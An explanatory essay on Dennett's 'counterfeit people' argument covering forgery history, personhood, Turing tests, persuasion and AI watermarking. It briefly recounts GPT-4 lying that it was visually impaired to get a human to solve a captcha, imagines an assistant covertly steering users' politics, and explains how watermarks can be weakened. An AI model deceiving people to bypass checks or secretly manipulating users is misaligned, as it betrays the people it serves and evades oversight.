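# Daniel Dennett's "The Problem With Counterfeit People"

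## What Dennett argued, and the comparison with counterfeit money

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) published the essay *The Problem With Counterfeit People* in The Atlantic on 16 May 2023. He called AI systems that can pass for human beings in digital settings "counterfeit people" and compared them to forged money. He described them as "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" because he thought they could destroy the trust that society depends on, and he wanted the law to treat their makers much as it treats forgers.

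Dennett taught for decades at Tufts University, where he directed the Center for Cognitive Studies and worked with scientists on consciousness and the evolution of minds. His former student Eric Schliesser, who read the essay in draft, remarked in *Counterfeit digital persons* (2023) that alarmism was out of character for him. In *The Singularity* (2015), Dennett had compared the singularity, the supposed moment when AI surpasses its makers and takes over the world, to an urban legend. He said the real danger was "basically clueless machines" with authority beyond their competence. He was still dismissing superintelligence in December 2023.

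Chatbots alarmed Dennett. In an October 2023 Tufts Now interview, *Daniel Dennett’s Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI*, he said that large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, were "largely unanticipated, certainly by me". By then he had devoted almost all his energy to the subject for months, and he told everyone he spoke to that he would be grateful to anyone who could prove him wrong.

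Two earlier texts influenced Dennett's essay. In the first, from 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed an "imitation game", now called the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a hidden partner and must say whether it is a human or a machine. Dennett had complained in 2015 that to laypeople AI simply meant passing that test. The second was *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, an essay by the historian Yuval Noah Harari published in The Economist in April 2023. Harari called for a law requiring any AI to disclose that it is one, arguing that democracy is a conversation and cannot continue if citizens don't know which speakers are human. He ended by assuring readers that a human had written the text, then added "Or has it?" to cast doubt on that.

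The philosopher John Danaher suspects that something more personal prompted the essay. On his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, he points to DigiDan, a chatbot that Anna Strasser and Eric Schwitzgebel trained on Dennett's writings. They put ten philosophical questions to both the chatbot and Dennett, then asked experts on his work to tell the answers apart. The experts did better than chance but sometimes mistook the chatbot's answers for Dennett's.

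Dennett argued that anyone can now make counterfeit people, that human beings can hardly help treating them as persons, and that the resulting loss of trust could bring down democracy and human freedom. He proposed three remedies. AI output should carry a watermark, a pattern that a device can detect, as many banknotes do. Companies should face strict liability, which is legal responsibility for harm without proof of negligence or bad intent. The law should impose severe criminal penalties for making counterfeit people and for "passing along" those that someone else has made.

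### The comparison as an argument

Danaher sets out the comparison in three steps. States are right to punish money forgers severely, because forgery undermines social trust. Counterfeit people are like counterfeit money in the respects that matter, so states should also severely punish those who make them.

The parts of the comparison match fairly well. The AI system, or the apparent human being it puts on a screen, corresponds to the forged coin, and whoever builds it corresponds to the forger. Someone who takes a counterfeit person built elsewhere and uses it on others is like someone who knowingly pays with a forged note. The law has long punished people who pass false money as well as those who make it. According to the history site Bunk, before North Carolina adopted the death penalty for coining in 1749, it put people who knowingly passed counterfeit bills in the pillory for two hours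 and then cut off their ears. In both cases, the public is everyone who accepts the thing as real because testing each coin or correspondent would make ordinary dealings impossibly slow.

No institution issues people the way a mint issues coins. A chatbot can also talk to and influence the person who has accepted it as real, which a fake coin cannot do. Danaher noticed that Dennett shifts at this point from money that damages trust to fake people that damage freedom, and he concluded that the comparison is not really central to the essay. On his reading, the underlying argument is that governments should outlaw whatever risks destroying democracy or freedom, and that counterfeit people carry that risk.

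That seems a fair reading, and it makes the history of money less important to his argument. Even if the history went wholly against Dennett, the case for a ban would still depend on his prediction about democracy. The comparison adds a precedent, suggesting that societies have met a threat of this kind before and found that harsh punishment was the right answer.

### What the history of money supports

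Dennett argues that societies treated forgery as a very serious crime from the beginning, in many cases a capital one, because it undermined trust. Schliesser agrees that forgery was punished severely but disputes the reason. He argues that rulers insisted on collecting taxes in the same currency in which they paid salaries, which gave them a power that forgers weakened. Schliesser thinks inflation and the other harms were real but minor, and were not why rulers made forgery a capital crime. Where gold and silver ran short, false coin even helped trade. He adds that the death penalty for forgery disappeared as sovereignty passed to parliaments and peoples from the start of the nineteenth century, as one would expect if the king had been the injured party.

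The old legal categories support him. In *Counteracting counterfeiting* (2007), a history of false money in early modern Europe, Jérôme Blanc and Ludovic Desmedt report that the Roman-law tradition treated any infringement of the royal right to mint as an offence against the sovereign's majesty. Seventeenth-century England treated it as high treason, hanging men and burning women for it. Attitudes changed a little later than Schliesser's account suggests: the Royal Mint Museum's *Counterfeits and cautionary tales* describes an 1827 trial at which two coiners were still sentenced to death for high treason. Kings also debased their own coinage while punishing private forgers, which suggests that trust in money was not their only concern. Dante denounced Philip IV of France as a falsifier of coin, and the name stuck to him for centuries.

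Tim Worstall, in the first comment under Schliesser's post, usefully distinguished two harms from counterfeiting. Passing off cheap metal as gold destroys confidence in the currency, while striking coins of the right metal outside the royal mint deprives the king of seigniorage, the share of the metal's value that he took for running the mint. England punished both savagely. Schliesser replied that Worstall's point was fair.

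Blanc and Desmedt retell a case from Samuel Pepys's diary for 1663 in which almost the only thing wrong with the coins was who had made them. A forger had been striking groats, small silver coins, that were as good as those in circulation or better, and had kept half the value for himself. If only the crown's rights had mattered, he would have been fully guilty. Yet the authorities neither hanged nor burned him, because they thought the cheat ingenious, they had never caught him before, and there was "so little hurt to any man in it". One diary entry is weak evidence, but it suggests that the authorities considered harm to the public even when deciding how to punish a crime that the law classed as treason.

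Injury to the ruler and injury to trust were also less separate than Worstall's distinction suggests. A church council of 1123 excommunicated counterfeiters both as oppressors of the poor and as disturbers of the state. Blanc and Desmedt connect the two injuries by explaining that people accept a coin partly from routine, because they expect the next person to accept it, and partly because they trust the authority behind it. A forger who usurps the ruler's mark weakens that trust, and people may then stop accepting coins routinely.

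Dennett's explanation fits paper money much better than coin. A banknote contains no silver, so the honest forgery that Pepys admired is impossible, and a false note is worth nothing once somebody spots it. The historian Carl Wennerlind describes on the book site Rorotoko how English reformers of the seventeenth century came to see trust as essential to all money, and therefore thought that paper could serve as currency. Political economists then concluded that people would trust paper money if it had solid assets behind it, honest directors in charge, and harsh punishment for anyone who undermined confidence. The death penalty here was meant to protect trust in the currency, as Dennett says. John Locke and Isaac Newton both took a prominent part in the debates over executing monetary criminals.

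Whether it achieved that purpose is less clear. In eighteenth-century Sweden, banknotes bore a warning that forgers would hang, and informers could earn 40,000 riksdaler in copper coin. Forgery still remained frequent, according to *1759*, a page of the history published by the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank. In 1759 a court called for two women to be put to death for making and passing false notes, but the king reprieved them. Blanc and Desmedt find a similar gap between law and practice in earlier centuries, when courts for a long time very rarely convicted private forgers.

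Even if Schliesser and Worstall are right, the comparison keeps much of its force. Dennett needs only the claim that some forgery destroys trust and deserves punishment for that reason, and base coins and false notes support that claim. A chatbot that poses as a lonely widow on a dating site is the same kind of forgery, because it is not what the other party takes it to be. Their objection does more to weaken his argument from the severity of past punishments. Executions for coining are evidence of how fiercely rulers guarded the mint, at least as much as of how badly anyone needed protection from bad money, so they lend little support to the "horrific penalties" that Dennett wanted for his own century.

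Worstall also wondered whether some AI might be objectionable only because the wrong people had made it. In Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher adapts this idea. He argues that kings resented losing power and benefit to others, and that something similar may trouble the "cognitive elite", by which he means people with advanced degrees, himself included, who have done well out of the information economy. He cites three early studies of different kinds of work in which generative AI helped less skilled workers most. A couple of studies found that highly skilled workers gained little. Because narrowing this gap threatens those who were ahead, talk of counterfeit people might be a distraction from a simpler fear about status and income.

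Danaher offers this as heavily hedged speculation about motive. He says that the equalising effect may not last and that the largest gains may go to the companies that own the models. He also grants that the suggestion does not address Dennett's fears about manipulation.

It looks weak as an account of Dennett in particular. The workers in such studies use AI as a tool, and their gains do not depend on anybody mistaking the software for a human being. An expert who loses ground to a novice with a good assistant has a different grievance from Dennett's. Years earlier, in his piece on the singularity, Dennett had considered the prospect of machines taking over expert work and was fairly calm about it. He thought doctors would become morally obliged to use a diagnostic system that outperformed them, and he could imagine law and science done by hand surviving as crafts, like artisanal pottery.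 His worry even then was that people would credit the machines with more understanding than they had.

### Whether the people are counterfeit

An illegally minted coin could still be made of good silver. Some of Dennett's readers think his own philosophy similarly commits him to accepting that an artificial mind could be a real mind.

The difficulty comes from his best-known idea, the intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In *Intentional Systems* (1971) he defined an "intentional system" as anything whose behaviour we can, at least sometimes, explain and predict this way. This very large class includes a chess computer, because the best way to anticipate its next move is to suppose that it wants to win and knows the position. A potted ivy that "seeks" the light around a corner also qualifies, though only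 barely. Dennett held that the computer qualifies because the stance works on it, and he refused to add that it must also really have beliefs.

Tim Sommers objected that a theory like this leaves little room between a real mind and a fake one. If the stance works on a chatbot, then the chatbot has beliefs and desires in the same sense as the chess computer, and arguably in the same sense as its user, so it is unclear what is left to counterfeit. Several commenters made a similar complaint under *Dennett on AI*, a post about the essay on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers. Dennett's own wording invited the objection. In the Atlantic essay, he described the human inclination to treat anything that talks sensibly "as a person" and explained this as adopting the intentional stance, as though they were the same.

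The philosopher David Wallace answered the complaint in the Daily Nous discussion. He pointed out that being an intentional system is a matter of degree. Humans are thoroughly intentional, thermostats hardly at all, and chatbots a bit, since the intentional stance helps with ChatGPT but "gives out pretty quickly". That judgement was about the models of May 2023, and it weakens as models improve. His other point, which doesn't depend on the state of the technology, was that Dennett had complained about counterfeit people, not counterfeit intentional systems, and that "person" never meant "intentional system" in Dennett's philosophy. The intentional stance might work equally well on two systems even if only one of them was conscious.

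Dennett's earlier work bears Wallace out. In 1976 Dennett, in *Conditions of Personhood*, wrote that intentional systems are "obviously not all persons", and he examined six conditions that something must meet to be one. It must be rational, it must be the kind of thing to which others ascribe mental states, and it must be the object of a certain stance. Those three belong together, and between them they define an intentional system. The remaining conditions build on one another:

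- **Reciprocity.** A person can take the stance toward others, and so has beliefs and desires about beliefs and desires.
- **Verbal communication.** Here Dennett followed the philosopher Paul Grice. To mean something by an utterance, a speaker must intend the hearer to recognise what the speaker intends, which adds a further layer.
- **Self-consciousness.** Dennett took this condition largely from Harry Frankfurt, who held that a person has desires about which desires should move him. A drinker who wants his wish for sobriety to win has such a desire. Frankfurt called a creature without any a "wanton", and Dennett could think of no plausible case of an animal that was anything else.

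Dennett's answer to the objection rested on this last condition. Language models, he argued, lack higher-order desires and so are not persons, however well the intentional stance works on them. Sommers came close to conceding the point.

He may have given up too soon. In a critique of Dennett's account of personhood, David C. Wilson observed that Dennett must, to be consistent, ascribe these higher layers by the same pragmatic test as the simple ones, and that he explicitly does so. If so, the objection applies again at the higher level. If it ever becomes useful to predict a chatbot's behavior by supposing that it wants to be rid of some of its wants, then it has higher-order desires and the barrier no longer holds.

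The 1976 paper suggests a reply. For most mental states, Dennett required only a pattern that an observer can find in the behaviour, whether or not the creature thinks any corresponding thoughts. He made an exception for desires about one's own desires. To act on one of those, a person has to argue with himself, or threaten or bribe himself, and this requires actually thinking consciously, in "a dialogue with oneself". Behaviour that looks convincing from outside would not be enough. By 2017 Dennett seems to have moved further in this direction. *Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk that builds on his later work, credits him with suggesting that genuine minds need parts with simple forms of caring and agency of their own, which modern language models perhaps lack. Both replies exclude chatbots, but they make personhood depend on what goes on inside a system, and the intentional stance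 was attractive because it mostly let one leave that aside.

A deeper mismatch with money is that an assayer can measure how much silver a coin holds, whereas Dennett thought that no such measure existed for persons. He held that the concept of a person is an ideal that human beings only approximate, and that any "passing grade" would be arbitrary. Nothing, in his view, could settle a serious doubt about whether something is a person. On this account, one can place a chatbot far down the scale, but there is no sharp boundary between real and fake persons of the kind that a law against forgery relies on.

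The law could instead draw the line at being human. The chatbot on the dating site falsely presents itself as a human being, and whether there is a human being at the other end has a plain answer, whatever philosophers decide about persons. Dennett might have accepted this with some discomfort, since he began the 1976 paper by insisting that membership of the species is not what matters about us. But he did not need a deeper difference between real and counterfeit people. As Danaher argues on Philosophical Disquisitions, even if artificial people equalled human ones in every important respect, most of the worry would remain, because powerful actors could raise larger armies of them, and control them more closely, than they ever could with human recruits.

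## How counterfeit people would damage trust and freedom

Dennett's case for banning counterfeit people depends on a prediction about how they would damage trust and freedom. He argues that people can't help treating a fluent talker as a person, and that once they learn some of these talkers are fake, they will begin to doubt the real ones. The companies and governments that control the systems could then manipulate the public, or wear it down until it stops paying attention. Meanwhile, the systems would multiply and evolve until nobody controlled them.

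In Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher reconstructs most of this argument as a sequence of thoughts that ends with the loss of democracy, which depends on active and well-informed citizens. He warns that the sequence isn't a valid deduction, so each step needs its own evidence. He leaves out the claim that the systems reproduce, which Dennett strongly emphasized.

### Taking a machine for a person

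Dennett called the inclination to treat a sensible talker as a person "almost impossible to resist, even for experts". Schliesser thinks this is too strong, because people have often managed to treat other human beings as things. He reads the claim more narrowly, as saying that companies can design systems that trigger the inclination. Dennett had worked around a laboratory robot called Cog and seen that even crude eyes make people feel that somebody is there if the eyes follow them.

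The claim covers both people who mistake a machine for a human being and people who know it is a machine but respond to it as a person anyway. The Google engineer who decided in 2022 that the company's chatbot was sentient belongs to the second group, since he knew it was software. Experiments have mostly measured whether people mistake machines for humans.

Experts on Dennett's philosophy often failed to distinguish his answers from those of DigiDan, a chatbot that imitated him. Schwitzgebel explains in *DigiDan's "Mistake"* (2025) that a team fine-tuned GPT-3, an early language model, on 15 of Dennett's books and 269 of his articles. For each of ten questions, the team showed 25 experts four answers from the chatbot and one from Dennett. The experts picked out Dennett's answer 51% of the time, compared with the 20% they would have achieved by guessing. The team had expected them to do better.

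The experts did worst where Dennett had changed his mind. One question was whether anyone could build a robot with beliefs. Eleven experts chose a chatbot answer that some robots already had them, and only five chose Dennett's own answer, that the best way to make such a robot was still to "have a baby". The chatbot had reproduced the view he held for most of his career, so the experts' knowledge of his books misled them. But none of them conversed with DigiDan. They only matched short paragraphs to an author, which is quite different from feeling that one is with another person.

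A 2025 Turing test by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, comes closer. They ran it on two separate groups of participants. Each judge held two five-minute conversations at once, one with a human and one with a machine, and then decided which was the human. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, significantly more often than they picked the real person. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from an even split. They picked GPT-4o only 21% of the time, about as often as ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, which got 23%.

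The two successful models had instructions to play a humanlike character, and they performed much worse without them, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Fluency alone therefore doesn't seem to be enough to fool people, since judges rejected GPT-4o about four times in five even though it was fluent. But the finding also helps Dennett, because if a model passes for human mainly when somebody tells it to, there is usually somebody to hold responsible.

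On 1 October 2026 the San Francisco company Tavus announced in *Griffin* that its new video avatar, also called Griffin, was the first model to pass a Turing test on a live video call. Griffin watches and listens while it talks, so it can nod, interrupt or wait as a person would. The company reported that 48% of callers took it for a real person.

Sina's Chinese-language article *首个通过“视频图灵测试”的模型来了* (2026) describes how Tavus arrived at this figure. Tavus recruited callers through an independent research platform and told them they would spend a minute talking with another participant about what they were most looking forward to that year. Afterwards they rated their partner on various qualities, and only the last question raised the possibility that the partner wasn't real. Of 54 people who had talked with Griffin, 26 thought it was human, compared with one of 41 for the company's previous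 system. Those fooled were on average 79% confident in their judgement. Most of those who grew suspicious did so within 20 seconds.

That is a remarkable jump, but Tavus didn't run the kind of Turing test that Jones and Bergen did. Jones and Bergen's judges knew that one partner was a machine and had a real person to compare it with. Griffin's callers expected a person, and nobody in the study talked to a real person without knowing whether it was a machine. If 95% of callers would have accepted a real stranger as human, Griffin is still easy to tell apart from people, but if only 60% would have, it is close to passing as one. The sample is also small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 61%. The Spanish blogger Alvy (2026), in *Griffin, la IA que vuelve a poner el test de Turing*, wanted a neutral team to assess the full calls and observed that people tend to change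 the rules whenever a machine is about to pass. Asking for a human comparison doesn't change the rules, because Turing's game had one from the start.

For Dennett's purposes, though, Tavus's set-up has an advantage over a proper Turing test. Victims of impersonation don't usually know that they need to judge whether they are talking to a human being. They expect one, as these callers did, and about half of the callers never stopped believing they were talking to one.

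The neuroscientist Anil Seth responded within days in Nautilus' *Creating Fake People is a Terrible Idea* (2026), calling Griffin "a terrible development" and quoting a whole paragraph of Dennett's essay in support. He expects scams, worse mental illness and the exploitation of lonely people, and he could not think of any legitimate reason to make an avatar indistinguishable from a person. He recalled a talk from about 2018 by a company that wanted to preserve the testimony of Holocaust survivors. It had begun with recorded interviews, moved on to generated answers to questions nobody had asked the survivors, and ended by proposing avatars of dead parents and children.

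Seth largely accepted the test result as Tavus advertised it, though he qualified it with "supposedly". His moral argument would hold even if the result were weaker, because a fraudster can succeed by fooling only half of the people he calls. Tavus has so far given Griffin only to selected testers, because the qualities that make it pleasant to talk to also make it easy to mistake for a person.

### Doubting real people

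Dennett worried more about the people who have not been fooled. He told Tufts Now that fake people would destroy "testimony and evidence" and leave everyone unsure whom to trust. In Danaher's version, people can no longer assume that a correspondent is real, so they always have to check, and eventually checking stops working.

Turing tests show how real people can be mistaken for fakes. When judges compared GPT-4.5 with a real person, they took the person for the machine 73% of the time. Specialists in Dennett failed to pick out the real Dennett about half the time. Both groups knew that a fake was present. Their errors show how hard it is for people to prove they are human once they are under suspicion, but not that meeting fakes makes anyone more suspicious in ordinary life. To find that out, researchers would have to expose some people to fakes and then compare how much they and an unexposed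 group trusted real strangers.

How suspicious people should be depends on how common fakes are as well as how convincing they are. If nothing in a conversation distinguishes fakes from humans, the chance that a given correspondent is human equals the human share of all correspondents. People can go on much as before, with some extra care about money, if one correspondent in a hundred is fake, but not if half are. Dennett's prediction therefore requires counterfeit people to be both convincing and common. Seth thinks social media is already moving that way. He describes conversations on X as increasingly peppered with AI posts and fears that people may "check out entirely".

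Schliesser doubts that the damage would spread so far, because much of life still takes place in person. Politicians vote and couples marry in person, for example. A commenter under his post added that the deception will end when a counterfeit person met on a dating site fails to appear at the restaurant, or when a fake parent who has been agitating online fails to appear at the school board meeting. Another commenter replied that school boards had moved to Zoom during the pandemic and that some support for online participation remained.

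Meeting at the restaurant is a good test for anyone who gets that far, but romance fraudsters usually take the money before any meeting. Until recently, a suspicious victim might have settled the matter with a video call. Griffin makes that check less reliable. The remaining checks are harder, since people must travel or rely on somebody who can vouch for the stranger.

Institutions already do some of this vouching. Schliesser lists passwords, two-factor verification, identity cards and passport controls, and describes societies' long-running arms race with identity thieves. He worries that fear of deception could lead governments to build a surveillance society in which everyone must continually prove who they are, which would also undermine trust and remove the benefits of open networks. This is a serious difficulty for Dennett, because a society that constantly demanded proof of humanity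 might keep out counterfeit people and still lose the easy trust between strangers that he wanted to protect.

### Manipulation and passivity

Dennett thought that whoever controlled these systems would control the public. Counterfeit people would exploit citizens' fears and anxieties and talk them into policies that left them open to further manipulation. Or citizens would stop paying attention and become "passive and ignorant pawns".

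These two outcomes are in tension, because a manipulator needs people who listen, and people who have stopped believing strangers online are harder to persuade. Dennett could answer that some people will be manipulated while others stop trusting, and that whoever holds power may be content with either. Still, evidence of growing suspicion would count against predictions of the most straightforward kind of manipulation.

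Experiments have repeatedly found that a conversation with a chatbot can change people's political opinions, and that AI can be as persuasive as a human. How much more persuasive AI would be if it passed for human is a separate question. To answer it, researchers would need to have the same system make the same case to people who know it is AI and to people who believe it is human.

Hidden control doesn't require impersonation either. Suppose the maker of a popular assistant had it subtly argue against its users' views on some economic policy whenever the subject came up. The users would know they were talking to a chatbot, but not that its maker was using it to change their minds. If this worked, the maker would have the kind of control Dennett feared.

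Open persuasion is just as much a problem for Dennett's argument. If AI can shift opinion even when people know it is AI, a law against counterfeit people would not prevent that influence. In Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher had already doubted that the threat to freedom comes mainly from AI's person-like properties. He thinks many other forms of the technology could pose it.

Impersonation does have political uses of its own. One is to exaggerate how many people hold a view. A thousand fake constituents who write to a legislator needn't be eloquent, because their apparent number is persuasive, but this stops working once the legislator knows they are machines. Another use is to befriend someone for months before asking for anything, which would be hard to study in a short experiment.

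Tim Sommers objects that harms like these are older than AI. Confidence tricksters and propagandists have always posed as friends, and Schliesser adds that about a century ago writers were already identifying how powerful interests controlled public attention. Danaher's point about armies of artificial recruits partly answers this objection. A government that wants ten thousand false citizens has to find, pay and supervise ten thousand people, any of whom may talk to a journalist or come to feel that the work is wrong. Software removes most of that expense and nearly all of that risk. The difference is one of degree, but it weakens one of the public's better protections, the difficulty of recruiting accomplices.

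Schliesser also rejects the premise that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed. He considers this an impossible ideal in a large society with a complicated division of knowledge, and notes that people have abused it to argue for taking away the vote. In practice, he argues, parties, the press, interest groups, academics and civil servants make up imperfectly for what voters don't know.

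Schliesser is probably right about how democracies work, but this weakens Dennett's argument less than it seems to. The institutions on Schliesser's list also have to know whom they are dealing with. A newspaper needs genuine witnesses, and an interest group that can't tell its members from fakes can't claim to represent anyone. Dennett wrote "informed (not misinformed)", and a system that tolerates a lot of ignorance may cope much less well with deliberate deception aimed at the institutions that compensate for that ignorance.

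### Copies that escape control

The boldest part of Dennett's prediction comes from evolutionary theory. He told Tufts Now that software copies with high fidelity and mutates extremely fast, and that faithful copying with mutation leads to evolution, which "can get out of hand".

Dennett took from Darwin the idea that domestication depends on control of reproduction. Farmers decide which cattle breed, but nobody controls the breeding of rats, pigeons or bedbugs, which have evolved to live well alongside people without belonging to them. Feral animals were once domesticated and then escaped, and Dennett pointed to the destruction that feral pigs cause in various parts of the world. In 2023 he believed software that reproduces outside human control had already arrived.

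Evolution also requires selection, meaning that some variants leave more copies than others because of their traits. In the Atlantic essay, Dennett says that human beings do much of this selecting by helping the most successful counterfeit people to multiply. For example, users might return to the chatbot they find most companionable, so its maker earns more and builds the next version along the same lines. Over several rounds, the product could become better at holding people's attention even if nobody at the company planned to manipulate them. Schliesser similarly writes that companies that design systems to fool people are mimicking natural selection.

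Dennett also drew on memes, units of culture that supposedly spread from mind to mind much as genes pass from parent to child. His friend Susan Blackmore had gone further and proposed technological memes, which other software could copy without a human mind in between. Sommers objects to the reliance on memes. A common complaint is that a belief or a joke has no clear boundaries, and that people tend to rebuild ideas in their own way when they pass them on. This complaint mostly doesn't apply to software, because a computer can copy a file exactly and anyone with access can count the copies. Dennett's reasoning about programs could therefore hold even if the theory of memes is wrong.

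The word "feral" fits AI models less well. A pig that gets into the woods can feed itself and breed, but a large AI model needs chips and electricity, and so far somebody generally has to pay for them. Companies choose which models to develop and which to retire, and Tavus decides who may talk to Griffin. That looks like breeding, even if the breeders have bad motives. Developers have less control over models they publish for anyone to download, since they can't recall the copies, but most of those copies still run because some person wants them to. A system that could earn money and rent its own computers would be much more like a feral pig.

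Dennett told a story about GPT-4 to show how far things had gone. By his account, during safety tests it persuaded a human to solve a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep machines out of websites, by claiming to be visually impaired. The story supports his worry about impersonation, since the machine gained something by passing for a person. It has no bearing on his worry about runaway copying, because it doesn't involve reproduction.

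### The most dangerous artifacts in history

Sommers thinks bombs and pathogens are worse, and in terms of lives he is plainly right. A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people in a short time. Dennett anticipated the comparison with bombs in the Atlantic essay and observed that counterfeit people, unlike nuclear weapons, can reproduce. But pathogens can too, and an engineered virus would do it without chips, electricity or paying customers, so reproduction can't be what makes counterfeit people the greatest danger.

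Dennett might have made a stronger case by pointing out that societies rely on trust to manage their other dangers. For example, governments have to believe one another's messages in a crisis, and the public has to believe health officials in an epidemic. Anything that badly damaged trust would therefore make bombs and pathogens more dangerous too. Dennett came close to this argument when he called trust one of the most important features of civilization.

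That would be a good reason to take counterfeit people seriously. Ranking them as the most dangerous artifacts in human history, as Dennett does, would also require evidence that the loss of trust will be very large and very hard to reverse. The experiments on imitation and persuasion don't come close to showing this. Trade has recovered from large influxes of bad coins, and people who have learned to doubt the faces they see on screens can still meet in person. Dennett's ranking is therefore best read as a warning.

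## The proposal to mark AI output with watermarks

Dennett thought societies could at least postpone this damage by adapting a method that already protects paper money. Many banknotes carry the EURion constellation, a pattern of small rings that stops photocopiers from copying them. In the Atlantic essay, he proposed that computer scientists put similar "almost indelible patterns" into AI output. Phones, computers and digital televisions would detect the patterns and interrupt the message with a warning. He admitted that the banknote system was not foolproof, but he thought almost no one would find it worth defeating.

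### What protects a banknote

Kuhn (2002), in *The EURion Constellation*, described the pattern as five circles, each a millimetre across and usually yellow. Yellow ink absorbs blue light, so the circles stand out in the blue channel of a scanned image. The copier searches for small circles there, then checks whether five of them are in the right positions relative to one another. If they are, it won't copy the page. Designers hide the circles in the artwork. On the American $20 note, they are the zeros of small yellow 20s scattered across the background.

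Photocopiers respond to the rings, but home computers, printers and scanners use a different detector. Murdoch (2004), in *Software Detection of Currency*, gave imaging software a picture of a £10 note that contained every known ring, and the software accepted it. When he added a single column of pixels at the edge, the software detected a banknote, even after he had blanked out the rings. In a talk that year, he listed Adobe Photoshop, Paint Shop Pro, HP's printer drivers and Canon's scanner software among the products with this second kind of detector. The detector is part of the Counterfeit Deterrence System, developed for personal computers by the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, a working group of central banks and note printers. According to Currency News, it depends on a digital watermark from the company Digimarc, whose contract runs to the end of 2029. Dennett's essay allowed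 for this, since he wrote that scanners respond to the EURion constellation "or other watermarks".

The banknote system gives Dennett a precedent for cooperation, since manufacturers adopted it voluntarily, without the laws he thought necessary. But they insisted on very few false alarms. Murdoch reports a statement from Adobe saying that it had turned down earlier versions for producing too many. The version Adobe accepted was easy to evade by rotating part of a £20 note by about 11 degrees or stretching it by a tenth.

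Banknote forgery remains uncommon anyway, partly because a forger who gets past Photoshop's detector still needs convincing paper and ink. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the central banks' group calls the system one of several layers, which work together with the public's own examination of the notes. By contrast, someone who strips the watermark from a chatbot's message needs to do nothing more to pass it off as human. The banknote detectors also act before a forgery exists, whereas the telephone Dennett proposes would have to detect a counterfeit person already talking to its owner.

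### Marking the fake or the genuine

Dennett would put watermarks on AI output, which he considers counterfeit, whereas central banks mark genuine notes. Central banks want their marks to be there, and a forger has to reproduce them. Under Dennett's proposal, the people most determined to deceive would have the strongest reason to leave the watermark out. A missing watermark would show that a message came from a human being only if every maker of AI complied.

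Partial compliance has some value. Suppose that half of 100 messages come from machines and that 40 of those 50 carry a mark. Of the 60 unmarked messages, 10 come from machines, so the chance that an unmarked message is machine-made is one in six, down from one in two without marks. But this assumes that deceivers use the same mix of systems as everyone else. If they all choose systems that don't mark their output, the marks identify only harmless machine messages, and the fraudulent ones remain unmarked.

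The opposite approach is to certify human beings. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a digital credential that lets people show they are human without showing who they are. An issuer, perhaps a government office, first checks in person or against a physical document that the applicant is a real person, and gives each person at most one credential. When the holder joins an online forum, their phone supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The forum sees a pseudonym that is unique to that site and stays the same on each visit. It can therefore limit each person to one account or keep out banned users, but it can't trace a person's activity on other sites, even if it colludes with the issuer.

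Giving people credentials restores the incentive behind the marks on genuine money, since the honest party wants to display them. It would be particularly useful against armies of fake citizens, because someone who wanted ten thousand accounts would need ten thousand credentials. It would do much less to protect the lonely widow on the dating site. A swindler could obtain a credential honestly, open one account and let a chatbot write every message, and the credential would still correctly show that a person holds the account.

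Personhood credentials can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. Adler and colleagues say designers must manage equitable access, free expression, the power of issuers and service providers, and robustness to attack. People without identity papers or a suitable phone could lose access to services that everyone else uses. A dissident may stay silent if she doesn't trust the cryptography to hide her from the government that issued her credential. An issuer that can refuse credentials can exclude people from public life.

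Schliesser's worry about a society that constantly demands proof of identity applies to the credential, though the credential is meant to prevent the worst form of such a society. Adler and colleagues fear that without it, institutions overwhelmed by AI will tie each person's legal identity to a complete record of what they do online. Their proposal is better than that, but whether it is better than what we have now depends on how many services come to require it.

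### How a text watermark works

An image has millions of pixels in which to hide a pattern. A sentence has only its words. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues described an early and influential solution in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). It works as follows:

1. The model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Before each choice, a program combines a secret key with the preceding token and uses the result to sort all the possible next tokens into two random halves, "green" and "red". The sorting changes at every step.
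2. The program slightly raises the scores of the green tokens before the model chooses. If "big" and "large" would do equally well, the green one will usually win. If only one word makes sense, the model uses it whatever its colour.
3. A detector with the same key later repeats the sorting for each position in the text and counts the green tokens.

Somebody writing without the key should hit green about half the time. If a text has T words (treating each as one token) and G of them are green, the detector calculates

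z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

which measures how far the count exceeds half, in standard deviations. The last column below gives the chance that an unmarked text of the same length would score at least as high.

| Text | Green words | z | Chance without a watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words, as generated | 130 | 4.2 | about 1 in 70,000 |
| 20 words, as generated | 13 | 1.3 | about 1 in 8 |
| 200 words, after rewording | 108 | 1.1 | about 1 in 7 |

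The first two texts are both 65% green, but only the longer one gives strong evidence. At that share, z grows with the square root of the text's length and reaches 4 at nearly 180 words. Rewording also weakens the evidence, because it replaces the model's words with someone else's.

Most chat messages are too short for reliable watermark detection. If Dennett's telephone gave its warning at a score of 1.3, it would wrongly flag about 13 of every 100 human-written messages of 20 words, and its owner would soon switch the warning off. Pooling messages would help, since ten from the same sender add up to 200 words and, at the same share of green, a score of 4.2 again. But the phone would then have to keep and analyse private conversations, and a swindler could weaken the signal by typing some of the messages himself.

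### What AI companies mark

Marking was largely voluntary until August 2026, when an EU law made it compulsory. The EU's code of practice for complying with that law exempts text shorter than 200 tokens from watermarking. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, puts that at roughly 150 words and reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, defended the threshold by saying that watermarking harms the quality of only very short texts.

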